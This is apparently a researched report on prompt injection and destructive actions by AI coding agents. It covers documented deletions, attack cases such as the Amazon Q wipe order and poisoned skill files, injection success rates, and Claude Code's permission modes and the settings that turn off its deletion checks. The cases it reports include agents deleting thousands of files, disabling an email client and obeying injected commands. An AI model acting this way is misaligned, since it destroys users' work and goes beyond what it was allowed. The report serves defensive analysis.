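The user had asked the agent to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of TechRadar's article. Most of the work went well, but one job involved rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, Windows pointers that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so its deletion extended through them to the working files outside the test environment.

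The deletion also damaged the database where Git stores the project's history, and the developer could not recover the earlier versions. Commenters on Reddit criticized the lack of a remote backup, which the command could not have reached.

SC Media UK mentions no attacker and does not say whether confirmation prompts were on. A prompt might not have helped much, since the agent would presumably have asked to clear a test folder, which was part of the job. Once the command started, there were only 103 seconds to notice the problem and stop it.

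Both articles trace back to a single deleted post, so the exact figures are uncertain. This type of accident is plausible, and agents had reportedly destroyed data without an attacker before. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware mentioned an entrepreneur's recent complaint that Replit's coding assistant had deleted an important database for no apparent reason.

The attacks on Amazon Q and jqwik users could work only if an agent followed a stranger's instructions, and no agent is known to have done so in either case. The September accident didn't depend on an agent following such instructions.

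### No confirmed deletion by chat message

None of these cases is a confirmed deletion caused by an injected chat message. CurXecute used a Slack message, but only in a demonstration with a harmless command. The instructions to delete came through an extension and a test library, and the planted error reports led agents to run test code.

The research study *Agents of Chaos* comes closer in one respect, because its eleven case studies include agents that complied with people other than their owners and agents that modified files. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client to try to keep information confidential. It did not properly verify that the sensitive information was gone. This damaged a working system in a research setting, but it was not a case of a stranger's message causing an agent to delete a developer's project.

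The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such deletions do not happen. A developer who finds an empty folder might reasonably assume that the agent made a mistake, particularly after reading about accidents like the one in September. The command that emptied the folder could also have deleted the log containing the injected message.

In the table, "demonstrated" means that researchers or users saw an agent take the action, and "attempted" means that someone released text meant to make agents cause damage.

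| Case | Demonstrated | Attempted | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurXecute, 2025 | A planted Slack message made Cursor run a harmless command | No exploitation known to CISA on 5 August 2025 | None known |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Nothing, because the agent never received the prompt | An order to wipe files and cloud resources, shipped in version 1.84.0 | None, according to Amazon |
| jqwik 1.10.0, May 2026 | Claude Code read the order and refused it | An order to delete all jqwik tests and code, published by the maintainer | None confirmed; one article reports missing tests without identifying a victim |
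| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code | None reported apart from Tenet's tests | None reported |
| Claude Code accident, September 2026 | Not a test | No attacker reported | 48,218 files and the project's Git history, according to one deleted Reddit post |

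## How often do agents obey injected instructions?

In an August 2026 evaluation of attacks aimed at theft and fraud, agents running Anthropic's 2026 models followed fewer than one in a thousand injected instructions. An OpenAI model facing the same attacks followed almost one in five when nothing reviewed its actions. Few researchers have measured how often agents obey injected instructions to delete files, and their tests are too small or too different from each other to give a reliable rate.

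The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The August results appear in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model, instead of a person, allows or blocks actions. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run the tests, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Anthropic had an interest in a good result, but it had no access to the scenarios, so it could not prepare its models for them.

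All 72 scenarios used indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs gave every agent the same browser tools over MCP, so the hostile text came from pages the agent visited, not from a chat message. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user. Anthropic lists stealing sensitive data, financial fraud and phishing for credentials as examples, but not file deletion.

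Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model in each permission mode. It used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at "max", its highest setting.

| Agent and model | Permission mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
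| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, in which software reviews actions | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access, the counterpart of bypass mode | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, these percentages correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720. If the bypass average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to two successes out of 2,160.

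The bypass and Full Access rows come closest to measuring whether the model itself obeys, because almost every action it requests goes ahead. In auto mode, a second model may block an action that the first requests, and Anthropic also scans tool results for suspected injections. In the Claude runs, two injections succeeded in bypass mode and none in auto mode. That difference could easily be chance, so the evaluation provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Far more injections succeeded against Codex in Full Access, and the success rate was about 69% lower with Auto-review.

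Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. The attacks worked better on OpenAI's models than on the other Claude models, even though tuning against a Claude model might be expected to have the opposite effect. This suggests that the gap between the two companies' models was real in July. However, nobody tuned the attacks against the models under test. A serious attacker would, since anyone can subscribe to Claude Code and test messages on it before sending them to a victim.

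The success rates also differed between tasks where tools returned text and tasks where the agent worked from browser screenshots, and OpenAI's model did worse on the browser tasks. A Telegram message or build alert arrives as text, so 19.03% may overstate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would obey one. About a week before Anthropic published, OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review, which the 5.83% does not cover.

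### What zero successes can show

A model that resists 720 attempts may still give in to the next one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no successes in n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720, the limit is 0.42%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success.

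But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. A model that resists an injection on the first run will probably resist it on the other nine, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. If they added none, the sample size would be 72 and the limit would rise to 4.1%. Models do vary from run to run, so the repeats add some information and the right limit is between 0.4% and 4.1%. Pooling the three Claude models does not help much, because all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

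Both limits also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers will look for whatever the test left out. Willison (2026) raised this concern the day after Anthropic's announcement, writing that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He worried about a software package whose setup instructions include an ordinary-looking step that downloads something malicious, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would protect against that.

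Less than three weeks later, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger, a well-known prompt injection researcher, had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time, by getting the agent to run harmful code without noticing. This is compatible with Trajectory Labs' result of zero, because Trajectory Labs measured how a range of attacks tuned on an older model performed against newer ones, while Rehberger built one attack specifically for this target. Trajectory Labs' result is closer to the situation of a developer whom nobody has singled out, while Rehberger's is more relevant to someone with a valuable project and a determined attacker.

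### From one hostile message to a thousand

Sending a message to an open channel costs an attacker almost nothing, so the rate per message matters less than the chance that one of many gets through. If n independent messages each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 0.09% rate for Claude models in bypass mode, 1,000 hostile messages have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% at about 770 messages.

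| Success rate per hostile message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Claude models, bypass mode) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.42% (upper limit for auto mode if all 720 runs are independent) | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review) | 45% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 19.03% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access) | 88% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Only hostile messages count toward n. A developer who receives 1,000 genuine build alerts has not taken this risk 1,000 times.

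The 59% is also very imprecise. Two successes in 2,160 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 0.01% to 0.33%, even if every attempt is independent. Over 1,000 messages, the chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 96%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is the weaker one, and older results show how far off it can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula's prediction is close for ten attempts, at 38%, but much too high for 100, at 99%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and succeed early, while attacks in others keep failing however often the attacker tries. VentureBeat reports the same pattern for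 Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula predicts nearly 100%.

The 59% estimate is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps sending similar messages. It could be too low for one who learns from each failure, since later messages would be more likely to succeed than the first.

An experiment with email, which is much like a messaging channel, gave a more reassuring result. Willison describes an assistant running Opus 4.6 that withstood about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. At a success rate of 0.09% per message, one would expect five or six successes, and the chance of none would be below 1%. The assistant's prompt helped, though, by telling it never to run commands, change its own files or reveal credentials on the basis of an email. A developer who uses Telegram to send her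 agent commands can't give it such a rule. Willison took the result as a sign that training had made injection much harder, but still advised against any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The cards cover more models than Trajectory Labs did, but each company designs its own tests and changes them over time.

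According to Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against these models and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker could revise them in response to the model's behavior, with 200 attempts per scenario. VentureBeat reported that in a February coding test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% over 200 attempts. The difference is probably due to better attacks rather than worse models, so the February and June figures are not directly comparable.

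Agents have generally been safer from prompt injection when coding than when browsing. VentureBeat found in the May system card for Opus 4.8 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. The added checks seem to account for much of the resistance in browsing, whereas the models in Trajectory Labs' tests resisted nearly every attack without them.

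Gray Swan's benchmark provides a rough check on Trajectory Labs' 0.09% bypass figure because it covers two of the same models. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. If the attempts are independent, the rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 are about 0.13% and 0.19% per attempt, the same order of magnitude as Trajectory Labs' figure. The two firms used different attacks and reached similar results, although both sets of figures reached the public through Anthropic. In its September card, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

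OpenAI has published less. In the spring, its card for GPT-5.5 gave only one injection figure, for known attacks on connectors to outside services. VentureBeat notes that the model scored 0.963 for robustness, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, so a newer model can be easier to fool. By August, OpenAI was reporting direct and indirect injection separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones. The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed slightly less often on indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

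OpenAI's rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.77%, while Trajectory Labs' is 19.03%, about five times as high. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use. The same is true of Trajectory Labs' percentages. Developers can use such figures to compare models within one test, but not across tests.

The next version, GPT-6 Sol, whose card OpenAI published on 7 October, did somewhat better. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that it scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. The failure rate for indirect attacks, which reach an agent through its tools, was therefore 2.87%. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, part of a separate line that contains its most capable models, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections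 than GPT-5.6 Sol". It also says the model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings. This second finding concerns the model's own misjudgments rather than attacks, but it is relevant to accidents like the loss of 48,000 files in September.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the July evaluation is at least one generation behind. Newer models aren't necessarily safer in every respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's finding that its new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents. OpenAI also found that the models had become less resistant in some ways to jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own rules, and adjusted them in response. Because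 jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, these regressions are not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra obeys injected instructions more often.

A year earlier, success rates were far higher. Gray Swan's attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI later trained to find attacks automatically, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. These percentages count scenarios in which at least one attack worked, so they aren't comparable to a rate per attempt such as 0.09%. They do show how much the results depend on the attacker, since GPT-5.1 would have looked fairly safe if only people had tested it.

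### Orders to delete

Security researchers often cite deletion as a reason to worry about injection in coding agents, but tests that measure it are much harder to find. *SkillShield* (2026), for example, lists deletion first among the consequences, before escalating privileges and installing a back door.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition that included a coding scenario in which competitors tried to make the agent run a destructive command presented as routine cleanup. A program checked whether the agent had run the command, and a second judge scored how the agent explained it to the user on a scale from 0 to 10. An agent that ran the command without justifying it scored only 2 or 3, which counted as a failure for the attacker. To score 7 or more, the attacker needed the agent to both run the command and defend it as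 the project's recommended practice. This scale suits the study of attacks that users don't notice, but the developer loses the files whether or not the agent defends the command. Success rates based on it would understate how often agents carry out the deletion.

A smaller study found signs that models resist deletion more than data theft. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios on agents that alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. Five scenarios, including a mass deletion of emails and a deletion of database rows, never succeeded, whatever the injection's wording or position in the task. The paper suggests that safety training suppresses destructive actions more reliably than forwarding emails or stealing files, but warns that this difference may not hold elsewhere.

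That explanation is doubtful. Two of the other scenarios in which injections never succeeded had harmless outcomes, one of them looking up a chief executive's contact details, and safety training would not be expected to block those. Injections also succeeded in two of the four deletion scenarios under each of two styles of wording. Two successes in four scenarios is compatible with almost any underlying rate.

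Other tests made coding agents run commands that did not delete files. *MetaPI* (2026) turns existing agent benchmarks into injection tests. In one example, the user asks the agent to repair a program that trains a small statistical model, and the injected text is in a comment left by the file's previous author. The attacker wants the agent to copy a system account file to a temporary folder. The judge counted an attempt as successful only if the agent actually copied the file, not if it just wrote down the command. The attack worked after eight rounds of refinement. The agent made the copy as if it were part of reproducing the bug, then finished the repair and passed the task with full marks, so a developer who checked only whether the program worked would not have noticed the attack. The command tool that the agent used to copy the file could also have deleted files.

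Injections succeed most often where agents expect to find instructions, such as in skill files, which developers install to teach an agent how to do a certain kind of work. *Skill-Inject* (2026) added instructions to these files that could be legitimate or harmful depending on the situation. Agents carried them out in 41.0% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash, and most other models exceeded 50%. Not all of these cases are failures, since agents are meant to follow skill files. A security warning in the prompt helped some models, such as Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference to GPT-5.1-Max.

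Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, used plainly harmful commands instead. They had six language models write innocent-looking descriptions for the skill files, then gave the files to Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. The success rate depended more on the agent than on the model that wrote the description. Yang et al. also counted a run as a success if the agent only showed an intention to execute the command, so their rates may overstate the damage, whereas the competition's scoring would understate it.

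Tenet Security's 85% success rate with planted Sentry reports may be too high, but a high rate is plausible because the planted instructions looked like part of the repair the developer had asked for. The thefts and frauds in Trajectory Labs' scenarios are easier for a model to recognize as attacks.

An injected order to erase the home directory, like the one in the Amazon Q extension, stands out as much as a theft does. An order to clear out an old build folder looks routine, but the developer could lose her work if the path points to the wrong place. The 0.09% rate may hold for the first kind of order, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for the second.

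## What can an agent destroy once confirmation prompts are off?

In bypass mode, Claude Code can delete a source folder, a cloud database or a folder of family photographs without asking, if its user could delete them. The main remaining protections are rules the user wrote beforehand and a built-in check on commands that would delete the home directory, the project directory or the whole disk. Less permissive settings, including one whose name mentions only edits, also allow some deletions without asking.

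### Six permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares six Claude Code modes by what runs without a prompt. In Manual mode, only reads do. Accept-edits mode adds file edits and a few file commands inside the working directory, which is normally the project folder. Those commands include rm and rmdir, which delete files and folders, so an agent in this mode can remove a project subfolder without asking. Claude Code's snapshots can't restore the subfolder because they don't cover shell commands.

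In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes, and Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. This block doesn't apply in terminal sessions that the user started with bypass mode available. The model still has instructions to plan without editing, but Claude Code runs any edit or command it attempts. Don't-ask mode refuses every action that would otherwise cause a prompt. It suits automated jobs that need only a short list of approved commands.

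In Claude Code's auto mode, reads and file edits inside the working directory mostly run without review, and a second model reviews most other actions, including shell commands. By default, the second model is supposed to block actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, and Git commands that discard uncommitted changes. Anthropic says Claude Code checks the repository's state before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, and passes the result to the second model.

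Bypass mode skips review by both the person and the second model, and Anthropic warns that it "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". It also removes the protection that other modes give to certain files, such as the .git folder, which holds the project's history, and .mcp.json, which lists its MCP servers. The CurXecute attack worked by getting Cursor's agent to write to a file like .mcp.json.

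A stranger's chat message cannot switch the mode, because asking Claude to change it has no effect. A user can't enter bypass mode in a session that started without it. A project's settings files can't turn on auto or bypass mode, but they can start a terminal session in accept-edits mode, so a developer who opens someone else's repository should check the active mode in the status bar.

### How many users skip prompts

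When Anthropic announced its change of default in August, it reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

A single click on a harmless test command is enough to count toward the 62%, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds, although Anthropic notes that the click saves a permanent rule for that repository. The 25% is a better measure of exposure, but it counts sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Neither figure is specific to people who use channels. They have more reason than most to skip prompts, so their share is probably higher.

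Users also remove prompts by writing allow rules, which approve certain commands in advance. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent because a script can do whatever a shell command can. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Either way, many sessions nominally in Manual mode would have run a destructive script without asking.

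Anthropic published the figures to argue for auto mode, and they cover the period before auto mode became the default. Auto mode ignores such broad allow rules, so a Python script that would have run without confirmation in Manual mode goes to the second model instead.

### The change of default

Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 28 September, according to Anthropic's release notes, it was the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider. Users who had set their own default kept it and received a one-time offer to switch. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organizations using Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law, and when auto mode is unavailable, for instance because the chosen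 model is too old.

After the change, users who had been running in bypass mode and accepted the offer gained a check on each risky command, but users who had never changed the settings lost most of the prompts they used to see. A notice at the top of their first session explained why.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. If a developer messages "delete the old build folder" from her phone and the project has two such folders, the agent is less likely to ask which one she means.

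### Nobody at the terminal

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the announcement of the first version, acknowledged that the older default meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". This especially affects channel users, who may come home to find that the session paused a minute after they left, waiting for approval to install a package. Bypass mode prevents almost all such pauses.

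By late 2026, a developer could avoid the pause without forwarding prompts to her phone. In auto mode, Claude Code rarely needs her input. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that makes Claude Code deny any call that would have waited for an answer and carry on with what it can do. She can approve routine commands in advance and leave the rest for later. Some work may be unfinished when she gets back, but the agent will not have run anything that required her approval.

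Scripts and build systems usually run Claude Code without an interactive screen, so it can't show a confirmation prompt. If the script sets no permission mode, the run starts in Manual mode and Claude Code denies every call that still needs approval. From 29 September until Anthropic reversed the change on 16 October, runs on outside cloud providers or with telemetry off started in auto mode instead. A second model could then have approved some commands that a script's author expected Claude Code to deny. Scripts can avoid this problem by setting the mode explicitly.

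Scripts can also use bypass mode. In a script, the few actions that would still cause a prompt in a terminal are denied, and everything else runs.

### Rules that still apply in bypass mode

According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the software checks each tool call in a fixed order. It first runs any hooks, which are scripts the developer has written to inspect calls. It then looks for a matching deny rule, followed by a matching ask rule. Next it applies the permission mode, and after that it checks the allow rules.

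Bypass mode approves nearly every call that reaches the fourth step. Hooks and deny rules can still stop a call before then, and an ask rule still produces a prompt. Allow rules are checked after that step, so if a developer allows only file reading and then turns on bypass mode, the agent can still run commands and edit files.

The protection a deny rule gives depends on what it blocks. A rule against the whole shell tool removes that tool from the model's context, so the model can't request it, but few coding jobs are possible without a shell. A rule against one command, such as rm, compares the text of each command with a pattern. Anthropic cautions that such a rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", since a command can be written differently and still run the same program. The rule is therefore a reasonable defense against accidents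 but a weak one against an attacker who can influence how the command is written.

For a database connected over MCP, the developer can add a rule that blocks the tool for deleting records. This rule is more reliable than one that matches free text, because the tool's name is fixed. It does not help if the agent can also reach the database from the command line with credentials stored on the developer's machine.

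Ask rules bring back the confirmation prompts that the user turned on bypass mode to avoid, so they make sense only for actions that are both rare and disastrous. An MCP server's developer can also force a prompt by marking a tool as requiring user interaction, and organizations can require approval for the connectors they manage. Both requirements hold in bypass mode.

On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode with administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. This protects much of the operating system from the agent. The agent can still delete the developer's own work, because doing so doesn't require administrator rights.

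### The check on critical paths

By default, bypass mode also keeps a built-in check on removals of what Anthropic calls critical paths. These include the root of the file system and the folders directly under it, the home directory, and the working directory and every folder above it. Claude Code checks rm and rmdir commands before they run, including those nested inside other commands or short inline scripts. If it detects that the target is a critical path, neither an allow rule nor a hook that inspects the call before it runs can approve the removal. However, a developer can write a different kind of hook that answers the resulting prompt for her.

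Claude Code treats some commands as critical because their target is uncertain. For example, a clean-up command may delete everything under a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the variable is empty, the command deletes everything under the root of the file system instead. Claude Code flags the command whether or not the variable is empty. On macOS and Linux, it also prompts before a recursive removal on a mounted drive, which could protect a connected external backup disk.

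Since 23 September, the terminal prompt for these removals has shown a two-minute countdown in bypass and auto modes. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody answers in time, Claude Code denies the command, tells the agent what to do instead, and lets the session continue. After three unanswered prompts in a session, Claude Code denies further critical removals immediately until the user sends a new message. In VS Code and the desktop app, bypass mode has denied these removals without a countdown since 22 October.

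This works well for a developer who is away from her desk, because silence counts as a refusal and the session does not stall. Before the change, bypass mode waited indefinitely for an answer, and auto mode left the decision to the second model.

Anthropic's September documentation describes the check as a circuit breaker that "guards against model error". Its coverage is much too narrow to defend against attackers. It applies only to rm and rmdir, and other programs can delete the same folders. Anthropic also acknowledges that the check can miss some commands, and any removal it misses will run in bypass mode.

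Most valuable folders are not on the list of critical paths. The home directory is on it, but the Documents folder inside is not, unless the session is running somewhere beneath Documents. Neighboring projects and all subfolders of the current project are also unprotected.

On Windows, separate PowerShell checks deny removals of system folders and the home directory in every mode, and any removal whose target ends in a wildcard. But bypass mode skips the check on the working directory, so the agent can delete the whole project without a prompt.

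Users can weaken the check with two environment variables. One of them, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_DANGEROUS_RM_TIMEOUT`, removes the time limit. The terminal prompt in bypass mode then waits until somebody answers, but in auto mode the second model decides, so refusal is no longer guaranteed in an unattended session.

From version 2.1.311, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` turns the prompt off altogether in bypass mode. Anthropic advises setting it only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without. Claude Code reads the variable only from the environment that launches the program, not from settings files, so opening a hostile repository is not enough to activate it. The variable also has no effect if the user has a deny or ask rule for shell commands, edits or reads. In an ordinary terminal session, Claude Code displays a line at startup when the variable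 is set. A developer who didn't expect that line can check her shell profile for the variable.

### Four targets under four modes

The table shows what Claude Code does after a stranger's message gets into the developer's Telegram channel and the agent follows it and requests a deletion. The results are for a terminal on macOS or Linux with default settings and no custom rules. The agent tries to delete the folders with a plain rm command and the database with a database tool or cloud command.

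| Target | Manual | Accept-edits | Auto | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subfolder of the project | Asks | Deletes it | Second model decides | Deletes it |
| The working directory | Asks | Asks | Asks, then refuses after two minutes | Asks, then refuses after two minutes |
| The home directory | Asks | Asks | Asks, then refuses after two minutes | Asks, then refuses after two minutes |
| A cloud database | Asks | Asks | Second model decides | Deletes it |

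Bypass mode keeps confirmation prompts for only two deletions, the ones a model is most likely to detect as an attack. The prompts therefore add little protection against the deletions a model is probably least likely to resist.

These rules would have blocked only some of the orders in the documented cases. The prompt planted in Amazon Q's extension told the agent to start with the home directory, and Claude Code would have stopped that step if the agent had used rm. In bypass mode, it would not have stopped the agent from deleting cloud servers and storage. An agent in accept-edits mode could have obeyed jqwik's order to delete tests, since tests are normally in a subfolder of the project.

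Accept-edits mode is still defensible for code that the developer commits often. File commands that run without approval are restricted to the working directory, and changes to the .git folder still need approval, so the developer can usually recover committed work. She could lose uncommitted work and files that Git doesn't track, such as a local database or a folder of test data.

In auto mode, the second model's default rules allow local file operations in the working directory but forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The agent will therefore probably be able to delete a build folder it has just created, but should be blocked from deleting a source folder with uncommitted changes. The rules also call for blocking the deletion of a database that the agent did not create and the user did not name. An injected order can name the database too, so this protection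 works only if the second model does not treat the injected text as the user's instructions.

If the developer has told the agent in conversation not to delete anything, the second model treats this as a reason to block deletions. But this instruction can also be lost when Claude Code summarizes the session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any action that must always be blocked.

### Codex, Cursor, Copilot and Gemini CLI

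Turning off prompts in OpenAI's Codex does not by itself give the agent access to the whole machine, because the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can do, is separate from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a local session by default has no network access and can typically touch only the current workspace.

OpenAI lists "untrusted", "on-request" and "never" as the three common values for the approval policy. With "never" and the default sandbox, an injected command could still delete a project subfolder, but the operating system would block it from removing the home directory or connecting to a cloud database. Full Access combines "never" with no sandbox, which removes these limits.

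Codex users can also send approval requests to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among the risks in the reviewer's policy. But the reviewer judges actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. Deleting a folder inside the workspace does not cross that boundary, so Codex would presumably never send the deletion to the reviewer.

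Cursor has a mode with the same name and a similar gap. According to Cursor's *run modes*, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and the rest go to a classifier, which can allow the call, ask the agent to try something else, or ask the user. A command that needs to write outside the workspace goes to the classifier, so a deletion inside the workspace should run without review. Claude Code's auto mode is stricter here because it sends the removal of a project subfolder to its second model.

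Cursor's counterpart to bypass mode is Run Everything, which uses neither the sandbox nor the classifier and is meant for users who accept the risk and want no prompts. *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that left its repository and deleted the user's Documents folder. According to a reply in the thread, Cursor's External-File Protection limited only the file-editing tools, not deletions from the terminal. The user's mistake was easy to make, because the setting's name suggests that it protects external files from everything. According to the same reply, Windows had no equivalent of the macOS sandbox, and with Auto-Run on, the agent would run destructive commands without confirmation. Cursor may have changed some of this since.

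GitHub's Copilot CLI turns off confirmation prompts with "--allow-all" or "--yolo", according to Docker's *YOLO Mode*. Gemini CLI also uses "--yolo", or Ctrl+Y during a session, whereas Claude Code users have to enable bypass mode at launch. Gemini CLI's shortcut makes it easy to turn prompts off for one tedious stretch of work and forget to turn them back on before leaving the desk.

The damage an agent can do with confirmation prompts off depends on the product. An injected order to erase the home directory would fail in Codex with approvals off and the sandbox on, produce a prompt in Claude Code's bypass mode, and run in Cursor's Run Everything mode. Docker, which sells the containers it recommends for running agents without prompts, writes that the names of these modes differ between products and the behavior is the same, but that is true only of the prompts.

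## Would asking a person, or a second model, have stopped the deletion?

A developer who has already approved dozens of commands would probably have approved the deletion too. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in their confirmation prompts, while auto mode blocked 89%. The study did not involve messages from strangers. Anthropic has not documented whether auto mode treats a chat message as the user's own words, which partly determines how well it handles such messages.

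### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered confirmation prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no harm.

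The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode, tested on the same commands, blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
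| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone catches 937 commands (89.0%), and the person alone catches 13.6%. Together they catch 943 (89.6%).

The person adds so little partly because the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

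But these testers had been answering many routine prompts. Someone who saw only the few commands that auto mode was unsure about might read them more carefully, so a person may add more than the 0.6 points.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer with unsaved work in the folder has more reason to read the command. But the study's commands were clearly dangerous, and an injected deletion may look routine. Anthropic does not break the commands down by type, so there is no separate figure for deletions.

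Anthropic sells auto mode, so it had an interest in the result, but the gap is too large for a modest bias to explain. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as auto mode did.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many confirmation prompts gradually stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. In the tester study, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

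Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. The tester study is better evidence because every tester faced a command that should have been refused.

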